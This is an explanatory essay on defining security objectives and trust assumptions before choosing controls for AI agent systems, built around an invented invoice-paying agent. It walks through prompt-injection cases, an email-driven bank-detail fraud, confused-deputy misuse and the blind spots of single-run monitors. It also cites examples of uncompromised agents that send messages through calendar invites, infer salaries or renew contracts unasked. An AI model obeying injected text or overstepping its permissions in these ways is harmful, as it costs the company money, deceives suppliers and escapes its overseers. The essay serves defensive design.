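# Setting security objectives and trust assumptions for AI agent systems before choosing controls

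## What an agent system is, and why its security starts with objectives

An AI agent system is a language model together with the software, tools, data, credentials and people through which it acts. The model itself only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command, sending an email or moving money. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent system more narrowly, as at least one generative AI model plus the scaffolding software that equips it with tools. People belong in the definition too, because the system's security often depends on someone reviewing what it did, and the quality of that review is easy to overlook.

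Securing an agent system means preventing certain effects, even when someone is trying to cause them. Vendors and researchers offer many techniques for this, such as filters, sandboxes, approval steps, and models trained to resist manipulation. A team that starts by choosing among them has skipped deciding which effects it wants to prevent and what it is relying on to prevent them. Long before language models existed, security engineers learned to make these decisions first.

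### The invoice agent

An invented example will serve throughout. A company, which does not exist, runs an agent that handles invoices from its suppliers. The agent

- reads 200 supplier emails a day;
- reads purchase orders (the company's own record of what it ordered and at what price) and supplier records;
- can edit the bank details in those supplier records;
- replies to suppliers by email;
- submits at most 40 payments a day, each of at most 5,000 dollars.

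A clerk checks the ledger every evening. So up to 200,000 dollars can leave the company between one check and the next.

### The agent loop

The software that assembles the model's input and carries out the actions it proposes is the harness. Anthropic defines it as the system that lets a model act as an agent, by processing inputs, orchestrating tool calls and returning results. In OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, the loop is the logic that connects the user, the model and the tools. A press report on that account, *OpenAI spills technical details about how its AI coding agent works*, sets out a cycle that it places at the centre of every AI agent. For the invoice agent it would go like this:

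1. The harness builds the input. This is one long text with the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the email that has just come in. Cloudflare's developer documentation also lists memory and retrieved context among the usual ingredients.
2. The model produces a continuation of that text. It is either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short structured request such as "fetch the purchase order with this number".
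3. The harness executes the call, using credentials that the company gave it.
4. The harness appends the result to the input and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

The harness also manages how much of this text the model receives, because models can process only a limited amount at once, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) explains. The harness therefore selects what the model sees at any moment.

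The model only proposes a payment, in step 2. Other software makes the payment through the bank in step 3. Between these steps, ordinary software can check the proposal and reject it.

### One channel for instructions and data

The loop puts the email, which anyone with the address could have written, into the same input as the company's instructions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the result in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, writing from the perspective of Perplexity, which operates agents. Plain text plays the role that code plays in ordinary software because it steers which tools the model calls. There is no binary distinction between code and data at this layer.

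Database programmers once had a similar problem, when customers typed commands into the field for their name. They solved it by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that the name could never run as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. The harness can label the source of each piece of text, and developers can train models to give some sources priority over others (usually called instruction hierarchy, which NIST lists among the novel approaches). But the labels are part of the same input, and the priority is a learned tendency. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a property holds only with some probability, which depends on the input.

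Prompt injection is text in content the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. An email to the invoice agent might contain a genuine-looking invoice and, below it, an instruction to replace the supplier's account number before paying. If the model follows the instruction, it proposes the edit, and the harness carries it out because editing bank details is one of the agent's normal tools. The attacker doesn't need a software bug. Li and colleagues describe a web page whose text leads a browsing agent to read the user's calendar and send the entries to the attacker's server.

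An agent cannot ignore every instruction in what it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that an agent has to learn how to use a tool from the tool's documentation, so some outside text must affect its behaviour. They compare the problem to programs that load new code while running. The invoice agent is an even clearer example, because an invoice is a request for money, and an agent that disregarded every request in its mail could not process invoices.

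### Objectives, controls and trust

A few terms are needed to say precisely what should happen instead.

- A security objective is a statement of an effect that must or must not occur, under stated conditions and against a stated adversary, and it names no mechanism. Example: while the agent is in service, nobody who can only send it email can cause a payment to an account that does not belong to the supplier being paid.
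- A control is a mechanism or procedure meant to secure an objective. Example: an employee phones the supplier before a change of bank details takes effect.
- A trust assumption is a property of a component or person that an objective depends on and that the design does not itself enforce. Example: the clerk would recognise a wrong payment in the ledger.

A component is trusted if the design relies on it, so that its failure can break an objective. It is trustworthy if someone has shown that it deserves that reliance. The supplier records become trusted once the design relies on them for a payment's account number, but nobody has shown them to be trustworthy, since the agent can edit them.

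The trusted computing base of an objective is the set of all components whose failure can break it. If the payment service pays whatever account the model names, the base for the objective above includes the model, the harness and the payment service. Christodorescu and colleagues instead define the base as the functionality whose integrity and confidentiality an attacker cannot affect, but they also count the model as a major part of it. These two statements are hard to reconcile for a model that reads strangers' email. Distinguishing "trusted" from "trustworthy" resolves the conflict, because the design relies on the model even though nobody has shown that it should.

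Their underlying worry is still a good one. They imagine a gatekeeper that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, and note that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. The 99% figure is only an illustration, but an attacker can send a hundred emails for almost no money. If each email is an independent attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

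An enforcement point (the older term is reference monitor) is a component outside the model that allows or refuses each proposed action. For example, a payment service that allows at most forty payments a day, whatever the model proposes, is an enforcement point for that limit. Stating the limit in the prompt does not create an enforcement point, because the prompt works only through the model.

The principle of complete mediation requires every request to pass the check, even if an earlier one was approved. An enforcement point can remove the model from the trusted computing base for an objective only if its decision does not depend on anything the model can change. For example, a payment service that compares the account number with the supplier record will approve a fraudulent payment if the agent edited the record beforehand.

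### Where official guidance stood in 2026

NIST's request came from CAISI, its centre for AI standards, on 8 January 2026, with comments due by 9 March. It covered systems whose actions make persistent changes outside the system, and it focused on the risks that come from having a model inside. NIST distinguished attacks through data during training or use, such as prompt injection, from backdoors deliberately placed in a model. It added that a model nobody has tampered with may still do harm, for instance by pursuing a misaligned objective, so a security objective can fail without any attacker.

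The summary of the replies, NIST AI 800-5, followed in May. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports widespread agreement among commenters that fundamental cybersecurity principles remain relevant to agents but need adapting. NIST did not test the principles. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the most common position in the filings, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was to extend existing frameworks rather than build a new regime. Large companies that already work to those frameworks would probably prefer that answer anyway, which is a reason to discount the agreement somewhat, though not to dismiss it.

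NIST staff and a co-author from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, published design tenets for agent identity on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, one tenet is to keep what an agent is permitted to do separate from what it decides to try. This is close to the idea of an enforcement point. By then US agencies had orders to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI", and CAISI had become CAISSI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* gives its full name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

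### From problem to objectives to requirements

One of the older principles is to draw up an informed, realistic model of the attacker before building the system, which Christodorescu and colleagues count among the methods that decades of practice have supported. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products (ISO/IEC 15408), turns this into a fixed sequence. The fifth edition of Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), replaced the 2022 edition in May 2026 and keeps the sequence. Its main changes are to terminology and conformance claims, along with corrections.

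A security specification begins by defining the problem in terms of threats, policies and assumptions. A threat is an adverse action that someone or something could take against an asset. For the invoice agent, an outsider might redirect a payment by email. A policy is a rule that the organisation or a regulator imposes, such as the company paying only against a purchase order. An assumption concerns the environment in which the product will run, for example that the clerk checks the ledger each evening. The standard takes the problem as given and offers no method for defining it, but notes that the usefulness of an evaluation depends strongly on how good the definition is.

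Next, the author states the objectives in plain language, without much detail, and divides them between the product and its operational environment, which includes the people who use it and the systems around it. Requirements come last. Functional requirements restate the product's objectives in a standardised vocabulary that is precise enough for an evaluator to check. Assurance requirements, from which the standard builds its evaluation levels, specify how the evaluator carries out the check.

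The author then has to connect the layers. Every objective must trace back to at least one threat, policy or assumption, and every threat, policy and assumption must have at least one objective that addresses it. The same two-way rule applies between functional requirements and the product's objectives. The author must also justify the claims that meeting the requirements achieves the objectives and that achieving the objectives solves the problem. The Common Criteria permits a "Direct Rationale" document, which omits the product's objectives and traces requirements directly to the problem, but the problem must still be defined first.

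Evaluators take assumptions as true and do not test them, so an author may make them only about the environment, never about the product's behaviour. For agents, a lot therefore depends on where the product's boundary is drawn. If a third-party component cannot be evaluated because the evidence is unavailable, it is treated as part of the environment, with an objective that it works as intended.

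A company that rents its model from an AI developer could follow this rule and still list "the model works as intended" as an untested assumption. Prompt injection is a reason to doubt that assumption. Evaluators can catch unrealistic assumptions, and ideally would catch this one, but the older method needs adapting in at least this respect.

### Starting from a list of controls

Suppose the team behind the invoice agent chooses controls before setting objectives. NIST's request groups controls into model controls, agent system controls and human oversight, and the team picks something from each group. It chooses a model trained to resist injected instructions, a sandbox for running code, and a manager's approval for every payment above $5,000. Together with the clerk's evening check, this set looks reasonable.

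The tracing rules show that two of the controls are wasted. The sandbox addresses no threat because the agent does not run code, and the manager never approves anything because no payment exceeds 5,000 dollars. Tracing from threats to controls reveals a more serious gap, because no control stops an outsider from redirecting a payment. The outsider sends an email saying that a supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number, and the agent updates the record. A week later the real supplier sends a genuine invoice that matches its purchase order, and the agent pays it into the outsider's account.

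The model's training did not help, because the false email read like an ordinary business notice and contained nothing that looked like an attack on a model. The clerk sees the right supplier, the right amount and a matching order, and will notice the fraud only if the ledger shows account numbers and the clerk knows the old one. An invented case proves little by itself, but the tracing rules exist to catch both uncovered threats and requirements that serve no purpose. The objective stated earlier covers this fraud even if nobody on the team had thought of it, because the objective is about money reaching the wrong account by any method.

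The team also can't tell from a list how strong a control has to be, because that depends on what happens when the control fails. A defence that fails one time in a hundred is probably acceptable if the failure leads to a clumsy reply to a supplier, but not if it leads to a change of bank details and an attacker can keep trying.

Catalogues of controls are still useful. Part 2 of the Common Criteria is a catalogue of functional components, and authors must, with some exceptions, take their requirements from it. Its entries list their dependencies, which makes it harder to overlook a requirement that another one needs. The catalogue also holds more experience than a single team could easily assemble. But authors use it only after writing the objectives, so they know what each entry is for.

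## Writing the security objectives

The Common Criteria leaves the problem definition to the author, so a team needs its own procedure for turning "we have an agent that pays invoices" into a short list of objectives. One workable procedure is to list the things that could be harmed, list the effects the agent can cause, and write an objective wherever one of those effects would damage one of those things.

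### Assets, outsiders and effects

For the invoice agent, the assets are the company's money, the bank details in its supplier records, the prices in its purchase orders and its ability to pay on time. The agent can also harm people outside the company, and a team that thinks only about defending the company will overlook them. A supplier could go unpaid or have its prices leaked to a competitor, and anyone who gets a false email from the company's address may believe it.

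OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, advises them to focus on effects that an agent can complete without another decision point. These include reading data, because a company can't always undo a disclosure. In one of the guide's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The agent may well propose both changes, but if the repository's rules block them before they reach production, the attacker has attempted the effect without achieving it.

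The invoice agent can complete four kinds of effect without anyone's consent:

- send money to any account number, within the limits on size and count;
- replace a supplier's bank details, which then stay wrong until someone corrects them;
- send suppliers any text from the company's address;
- leave an invoice unpaid.

No tool performs the last one, so a team that works only from the list of tools will miss it.

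### The five parts of an objective

A complete objective has five parts. For the payment fraud described earlier, they are:

- who or what it protects: the company's money;
- which effect must not occur: a payment reaches an account that does not belong to the supplier being paid;
- under which conditions: while the agent is in service;
- against which adversary: anyone who can only send the agent email;
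- with what tolerated loss: none.

Li and colleagues list several classes of adversary that could fill the fourth slot, including people who supply content the agent reads, providers of components such as the model or a tool, network attackers, insiders, and people with access to a user's device. The choice affects how hard the objective is to meet. A company can reasonably hope to keep an email sender from redirecting a payment, but the administrator of the payment service is much harder to stop. The slot can also be filled with "nobody", because some failures don't need an adversary. For example, Li and colleagues mention that recovery mechanisms may replay an action, which could pay a supplier twice.

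The tolerated loss determines how strong the controls must be. It can be "none", but that rules out any design whose only defence sometimes fails.

### Two statements that are not objectives

"The agent resists prompt injection" describes the model without specifying an effect. The company could still lose money even if the agent resists every injection, as in the bank-change fraud described earlier. An injection can also succeed without causing harm, for instance by making the agent sign its replies with a rhyme.

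In its reply to NIST's request, Anthropic (2026) observes that the same model failure does far less damage in a tight sandbox with few tools than with broad file access and stored credentials. It recommends asking how much damage a compromised model could do instead of whether an attacker can compromise it. Anthropic sells models, so it has some interest in moving attention away from them, but I think the argument is right. The rewritten objective names the effects: "Nobody who can only send the agent email can cause it to pay a wrong account or disclose one supplier's prices to another."

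"Use a sandbox" describes a mechanism. To find the objective behind it, the team has to ask which effect the sandbox would prevent. A plausible answer is "Nothing the agent reads can lead it to change data on a company computer, other than supplier records and payments, in a way that last night's backup can't undo." The invoice agent runs no code, so it already meets this objective unless the harness has a flaw. Meeting it with a coding agent would take quite a lot of work, and a sandbox would be an obvious candidate.

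### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually sort harms into these three categories, and a team can use them to check its list for gaps.

Confidentiality fails when information reaches someone who should not have it. Li and colleagues note that agents need many kinds of private data to be useful, and that this data spreads through tool results, working files and saved memory. For example, the invoice agent might tell one supplier what a competitor charges.

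Integrity fails when someone or something alters data, decisions or actions in an unauthorised or unintended way. Li and colleagues include cases where malicious influence makes the agent do its work badly, such as buying from one vendor when another offers the same quality for less. *SPA* (2026), which describes a design for long-lived agents, restates the classical rule to say that untrustworthy information should not influence actions that require trustworthy inputs.

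An objective can apply this rule to one part of an action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) gives the example of a message whose recipient must come from trusted data while its text may come from a web search. Similarly, an email to the invoice agent may supply the invoice number for a payment, but not the account number.

Availability fails when the agent stops doing its job. It may get stuck in a loop of retries, or an attacker may exhaust its resources by exploiting how much computation language models need. Someone could flood the invoice agent with long emails until genuine invoices wait for days.

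### Harm within granted permissions

Anthropic argues that NIST's existing guidance covers outsiders who attack a system and people who deliberately misuse it, but has no category for an uncompromised agent that does harm while staying within its permissions. NIST defines an incident as something that jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority", but in these cases the user granted the authority. However, NIST's January request mentioned harm from models nobody had tampered with, so the centre that received Anthropic's reply already knew of the problem.

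In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent without email access discovers it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invite. The message goes out even though the agent has met the objective "The agent does not send email." A better objective names the effect: "No text written by the agent reaches anyone but its user, unless the user approved sending that text to that person." This also covers shared documents, file names and any other channel the agent might find.

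In another, an agent barred from the HR system deduces salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. Anthropic says that this does not breach confidentiality in the technical sense, because the agent had permission to read every document. That is true if the objective covers only access to documents, but an objective can cover the salaries themselves: "Nobody learns from the agent an individual salary that HR would not give them, whatever sources the agent combined." Under this stricter wording, the agent would have to refuse some ordinary budget questions, such as a manager's request for the wage bill of a team with one member, because the answer would reveal that person's salary.

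In a case from OpenAI's guide that is close to the running example, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract. The objective "The agent pays only for things an employee has ordered" would rule this out.

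No wording of a security objective works when nobody can tell in advance what the user wants. Anthropic describes a user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The agent deletes everything in either group, but the user meant only the emails in both. Anthropic presents this as a harmful interpretation, though it is arguably the more literal one. An objective such as "the agent does what the user intended" doesn't help, because nobody can check it without asking the user. The calendar case is a milder version of the problem because a user who asked the agent to let a colleague know about a delay might be glad that it found a way to do so.

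Anthropic acknowledges that whether a behaviour counts as a failure often depends on context, intent and consequences, which no definition can settle in advance. It wants a shared vocabulary and does not expect a clear-cut test. Where intent is unclear, a security objective can still limit how large or how permanent the effect may be. For example, "The user can recover any email within 30 days of the agent deleting it" protects the user whichever reading of the instruction is correct.

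### Objectives about one run and objectives about two

A run is the complete record of what an agent read and did over some period, such as a day. One run is enough to check the objective "no payment exceeds 5,000 dollars". The first payment above the limit violates the objective, and an enforcement point can block that payment when the agent proposes it.

"Email text never changes the payee" is harder to check because it requires comparing two runs. A single day's log can show an email followed by a payment, but it can't show where the money would have gone if the email had been different.

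The strict form of this idea is called non-interference. For a run $r$, let $C(r)$ be the data that the company's own staff control, meaning the purchase orders, the supplier records as they stood at the start, and the standing instructions. Let $A(r)$ be the list of accounts that receive money. Then the objective is

$$\text{for all runs } r, r': \quad C(r) = C(r') \;\Rightarrow\; A(r) = A(r').$$

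The condition does not restrict the emails, so the accounts must match however much the emails differ. No useful invoice agent could satisfy this, because the accounts should differ between a day with an invoice and a day without one.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, use a relaxed version, with a function $D$ that picks out the part of the input that may legitimately matter. They apply it to secret information, but it works for untrusted information too. Let $E(r)$ be the emails, and let $D(E(r))$ be the list of orders for which an invoice arrived, with the amounts. The objective becomes

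$$C(r) = C(r') \text{ and } D(E(r)) = D(E(r')) \;\Rightarrow\; A(r) = A(r').$$

If the company data and the invoices are the same on two days, the agent must send money to the same accounts on both days, whatever else the emails contain.

Pandey and colleagues illustrate the confidentiality version with a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, the same busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offered slots are free, so each offer looks fine on its own. Someone has to compare the runs to see that the offer depends on why the user is busy.

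This matters for enforcement because an enforcement point normally observes only one run. Every run matches itself, so any run considered alone satisfies the definition. A monitor that never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run, so it misses every violation. Pandey and colleagues prove this for any monitor of single runs, however capable the model inside it.

The researchers also tested nine language models as judges on artificial pairs of runs, with 30 trials per model. When the models judged one action at a time, eight blocked nothing and the ninth intervened in three trials, about as rarely as it did on harmless runs. When shown both runs together, eight models flagged all 30 pairs and one flagged 17. A separate audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no such leak in 80 trials. The work therefore shows that monitors can miss this kind of leak, but not that agents often leak this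 way.

A language model may also act differently on the same input by chance, so the objective must compare probabilities. Changing the irrelevant parts of the emails must not change how likely each account is to receive money. No finite number of test runs can show with certainty whether this holds for an arbitrary agent. *PACE* (2026), a paper on controlling agents' tool calls, therefore treats this property, called probabilistic non-interference, as a yardstick and does not claim to achieve it.

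A team that insists on a two-run objective can accept false alarms, audit pairs of runs afterwards, compare runs during operation, or keep the information from influencing the agent at all. Costa and colleagues consider full non-interference too restrictive for their agents. Once an agent has called a tool that may read something secret, full non-interference would essentially forbid any tool call that may write where outsiders can see. They enforce a weaker property that stops direct data flows, but an observer could still infer information from the agent's choice of tools.

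A one-run objective that prevents most of the same failures is often better. For the invoice agent, it could be "every payment goes to the account that an employee confirmed for the supplier named on the order". Anyone with the payment log and the confirmed records can check it. However, someone could still send an email that persuades the agent not to pay a rival's invoice. This would change which accounts are paid without sending money to a wrong account, so an availability objective has to cover that case.

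### How much can happen before someone decides

OpenAI's guide defines three terms that help with setting the tolerated loss.

- The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. For the invoice agent this includes every supplier record and, because it can write any account number, practically every bank account in the world.
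- The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after the controls have done their work. A working check on changes of bank details would shrink it while leaving the reachable surface as it was.
- The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before an independent decision is required.

For payments, the maximum completed effect is what can leave the company between two evening checks, or $40 \times 5{,}000 = 200{,}000$ dollars.

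This figure is only right if the clerk can detect the fraud during the evening check. If the ledger omits account numbers, the clerk will approve the fraudulent payments every evening until a supplier complains, and after 20 days the loss could reach 4 million dollars. A false account number in the supplier records would also redirect payments that staff make themselves, and the figure doesn't include those losses.

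Suppose the company decides it could absorb a loss of $200,000 once, but not twice. Its loss ceiling is then $200,000 per incident, and it needs to catch a fraud on the first evening. If it could absorb only $50,000, it would have to reduce the limit to ten payments a day or lower the maximum payment.

Information disclosure needs a separate security objective because a dollar limit doesn't work for it. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply can stop it from being sent, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another permitted path.

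### Five goals from a paper on delegation

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, provide a good model of how to write objectives. They consider a person who gives an agent some authority, part of which the agent passes on to other agents. Their adversary can control everything that any of the models writes, and can also steal credentials and replay network traffic. Under stated trust assumptions about the surrounding infrastructure, they set five goals:

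- G1: a hijacked agent cannot exercise authority beyond what someone explicitly delegated to it.
- G2: each further delegation can only narrow the authority.
- G3: nobody can use a stolen credential outside the workload (the particular running program) that it was issued to.
- G4: the operator can promptly revoke a compromised agent's authority.
- G5: every privileged action can be traced back through the chain of delegations.

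Most of these goals state an effect and a condition, and none specifies a product or technique. The paper derives its eight requirements, such as short-lived credentials and decisions made outside the model, only after setting the goals. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on these principles, but a reader can accept the goals and meet them another way.

Putting the goals into the five-part form also reveals weaknesses. G4 uses "promptly" without setting a time limit. The invoice agent could probably submit its 40 payments within minutes, so revoking its authority in the evening would not protect any of that day's money. G2 is sensible, but it is closer to a design rule than to an effect. The goals also omit availability and harm to outsiders.

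More seriously, G1 depends on what the person delegated. Dantuluri and Sundi describe a "confused deputy", an agent that an attacker manipulates into misusing its legitimate authority. The company has explicitly authorised the invoice agent to edit bank details and make payments. The bank-change fraud uses this authority, so G1 can hold while the money goes to a criminal. Dantuluri and Sundi report that their system blocks confused deputies in tests, presumably because the authority delegated in those tests was narrow enough to exclude the misuse. A company can't rely on this when the harmful action and the useful one need the same permission, so it also needs objectives about the outcome.

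### The invoice agent's five objectives

All five apply while the agent is in service.

1. **Payee.** Nobody who can only send the agent email can cause a payment to an account that does not belong to the supplier being paid. Tolerated loss: none.
2. **Loss ceiling.** Even if an attacker dictates everything the model writes, or the model simply makes mistakes, payments that go to a wrong account or that no employee ordered total at most 200,000 dollars per incident.
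3. **Confidentiality.** No outsider learns another supplier's prices or bank details from anything the agent sends, whether through an attack or a mistake. Tolerated loss: none.
4. **Availability.** Every valid invoice leads to a correct payment or reaches a clerk within five working days, even if an outsider sends 10,000 emails a day. Tolerated loss: the delay of up to five days.
5. **Third parties.** Nobody who can only send the agent email can cause it to send anyone a request for money or passwords. Tolerated loss: none.

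The fifth objective protects suppliers, who would have good reason to trust a request from a customer's real address.

The fourth objective sets a deadline for each invoice so that the company can identify any invoice that was late. An average payment time would be harder to check because no single invoice can violate it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) places service level agreements, which can contain averages like this one, among the policies that no property of single runs can express.

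The confidentiality objective is the most likely to need two runs. A price copied into a reply is visible in one run, but a reply such as "we can't pay that much" might reflect a competitor's price, and only comparing two runs would show whether it does. The company could limit the objective to copied figures and accept the remaining risk, provided it writes this down.

### Settling conflicts

The objectives conflict with each other and with the purpose of having an agent. A supplier that really has changed banks wants its money now, while the payee objective requires someone to confirm the change first. The company can compare how reversible the two failures are. It can make up for a late payment with an apology and perhaps some interest, but it may never recover money sent to a criminal. So the payee objective should take priority, and the agent should hand the case to a clerk. This already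 counts as success under the availability objective, which removes most of the conflict.

Security objectives also need to leave the agent useful. Anthropic points out that if every action needs human approval, much of the benefit disappears and the person might as well do the task. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools. If a clerk needs ten minutes to check a payment, checking two unusual ones a day takes 20 minutes, while checking all 40 takes six hours and 40 minutes. The first is a reasonable amount of work to meet the payee objective, but with the second the clerk is effectively doing the agent's job.

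The person accountable for the losses should make these decisions. For the invoice agent, that is probably the head of finance, not the team that built it. The third-party objective needs more care because the company would be risking a supplier's money for its own convenience. If the agent occasionally needs to request a refund, a clerk can send that email instead.

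## Recording the trust assumptions

The invoice agent's objectives depend on trust assumptions the company has not checked. For instance, the loss ceiling holds only if the clerk notices a wrong payment the same evening. Writing these assumptions down gives the company a list of things to check and shows which objectives are at risk if an assumption is false.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of recording trust assumptions comes from requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system must do before anyone builds it. In 2001 Viega, Kohno and Potter warned that developers often assume their code will run in a non-hostile environment. Their example was a secret hidden in a program's code, which anyone can find by examining the program file. In *Using trust assumptions with security requirements*, Haley, Laney and colleagues (2005) quote their warning that a project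 is "doomed from the start" if it doesn't recognise its trust relationships while setting its requirements, and offer a method for recording trust assumptions.

Haley and colleagues define a trust assumption as an analyst's assumption that a security requirement can depend on certain properties of part of the system. The system includes people, equipment and networks as well as software.

Their example is a requirement that computers keep running for eight hours after a power failure. The analyst adds backup generators, but an attacker who controls the generators could stop them from starting. So the analyst has to ask whether the manufacturer left a way for an attacker to gain control, and then perhaps whether the manufacturer's suppliers did. At each step the analyst can either investigate further or assume the answer and stop. In most situations it is reasonable to trust the manufacturer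 and record that decision.

Haley, Laney and colleagues (2008) point out in *Security Requirements Engineering* that every security argument assumes, at minimum, that everything outside the analysis does no harm. Most analysts leave out the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Ken Thompson showed in his 1983 Turing Award lecture that a compiler could insert a secret entrance into the programs it builds. Few companies could afford to check their compiler thoroughly, so trusting it may be the right choice, but analysts make that choice only if they have thought about the compiler.

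Haley and colleagues want each trust assumption to have its own supporting argument. They don't expect a proof, because a proof would have to rule out both malice and accident. They tried their framework on an air traffic control project, which suggests that engineers can use it on real systems but doesn't show that it prevents breaches.

### Trust in what, and for what

Haley and colleagues adapt an older definition of trust as a belief in someone's competence, honesty, security and dependability "within a specified context". A statement of trust therefore needs to name at least a component, a property and some conditions. For example, the company might trust the clerk to notice a wrong amount when there are 40 payments to check, but not when there are 400. It might not trust the clerk to notice a wrong account number in either case.

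A plain label of "trusted" or "untrusted" omits the property a component is trusted for and the conditions under which that trust holds, so two sensible designs can give the same component opposite labels. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a system that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. It treats the model as untrusted and the underlying infrastructure as trusted. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) does roughly the reverse. It assumes that the model service follows its specification and that the adversary is the host, meaning whoever runs the agent's software.

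The labels differ because the objectives differ. Errico wants to block harmful actions even when an attacker has manipulated the model. Grigor and colleagues want an outsider to be able to check that a trading agent's decisions came from the agent, and that its operator didn't replace them.

The same person can need two labels within one design. In *Agent libOS*, a runtime for long-lived agents, Zhang (2026) counts the human operator as part of the trusted computing base when they grant an approval, but assumes that an attacker may control the free text people type in reply to the agent. Both assumptions are reasonable, because a person can make a sound yes-or-no decision and still paste in a paragraph that contains an injection.

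AARM's label for user input obscures a similar distinction. Errico lists user input as untrusted, yet AARM judges whether each action fits by comparing it with the user's original request. The design therefore relies on the request as evidence of what the user wants, without assuming that it complies with the company's rules.

### The register

A register with one row per assumption can hold this information. Each row has eight fields:

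- the component, which may be a person or an outside company;
- the property that the design needs it to have;
- the conditions under which it needs to have that property;
- the objectives that depend on it;
- the evidence that the assumption is true;
- the owner, who answers for keeping the row correct;
- what happens if the assumption is false;
- the event that should make the owner reconsider it.

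A component gets several rows if the design relies on it for several properties. One assumption can also support several objectives, and some objectives need more than one assumption. For example, the loss ceiling holds only if the payment service enforces its limits and the clerk checks the ledger.

Sometimes only one of several assumptions needs to hold. If two clerks checked the ledger independently, the company would need only one of them to notice the fraud. This doesn't help if both would miss it for the same reason, such as a ledger that omits account numbers.

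The register needs separate fields for evidence and consequences because, as Haley and colleagues explain, the chance that an assumption is false differs from the chance that an attacker can exploit the resulting weakness. For example, if a corrupted compiler inserts a backdoor into a login program that the company doesn't use, the assumption about the compiler is false but no harm results. An assumption that is probably true may still deserve a lot of attention when the company would lose everything if it turned out to be false.

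A team can also remove a row by enforcing or proving the assumed property, though this usually has drawbacks. Grigor and colleagues replace the assumption of an honest host with cryptographic proofs of what the model service returned. They report an overhead of typically less than three times a direct call. The proofs rely on other assumptions, such as that nobody can break standard cryptography. They also don't stop a host from withholding or delaying an answer, so a company that cares about availability would still need a row for the host.

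### Going through the components

A team can fill the register by taking each component in turn and asking what would go wrong if it failed.

An enforcement point placed next to the harness can still depend on it, though designers often call the harness untrusted. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks an agent's tool calls by fixed rules, without a language model. The gate needs the harness to show it each call and to deliver genuine approvals, and Zhang and colleagues state that excluding the rest of the harness from the trusted computing base doesn't remove these dependencies. They connected the gate to three existing harnesses, which differ in how much enforcement they allow. Where a harness only lets the gate observe, the gate can report a bad call but can't stop it. Reporting every call to the gate is therefore a different property from waiting for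 its permission before every call.

One version of AARM is a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway can't check calls that reach a tool by another route, so relying on it means assuming that the network sends all tool traffic through it.

Tools need rows for what they do and for who supplies them. AARM can restrict the parameters an agent passes to a tool, but it can't prevent the tool from ignoring them, so Errico calls tools partially trusted. Agent libOS trusts each provider only as far as its declared boundary requires. But Zhang notes that some tool programs run with the full rights of the host's account. A malicious one could do much more than its declaration allows. The row should therefore record whether anything enforces the boundary or the supplier has only promised to respect it.

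The credential service issues the keys and tokens that let the agent use its tools. Dantuluri and Sundi's authorisation broker, which binds each token to one running program, withstood all 11 attacks on its design and all 200,000 forged tokens in their tests. In a further test, they let the attacker present the victim's program identity, and a stolen token then worked. They reasonably report this as an assumption rather than a flaw. But a company that adopts the broker also adopts the assumption, so it needs evidence that its own identity system makes such impersonation difficult.

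Many agents lack even this protection. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, warns that anyone who obtains an ordinary API key can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. For such a key, the owner would have to sign a register entry assuming that nobody else can read any place where the key appears, which few owners could do with confidence.

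Stored memory is whatever the agent saves and reads again later. Errico treats it as untrusted because an attacker can plant false information that affects later sessions. In AGATE, text from a remembered conversation can't authorise anything, so decisions about who may do what don't depend on that text being true. The invoice agent can write an account number in its supplier records today and pay into that account next week, so those records are memory too, although the company would probably think of them as a database. They have no protection like AGATE's.

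The company relies on the model provider to run the model version the company chose, keep the text it receives confidential, and stay in service. These assumptions are about the provider's business and computers, so how the model behaves when it reads a hostile email needs its own row.

The user may be an adversary, depending on who operates the agent. Zhang and colleagues consider a user who gives the agent a harmful task in a company where someone else sets the rules. For a personal agent, the user and the operator are the same person, so no one can enforce rules against that user. A design that lets agents ask questions may also rely on well-meaning users to refuse to answer some of them. NIST points out that an agent can ask its user for more information in the middle of a task, and that it might ask for a password.

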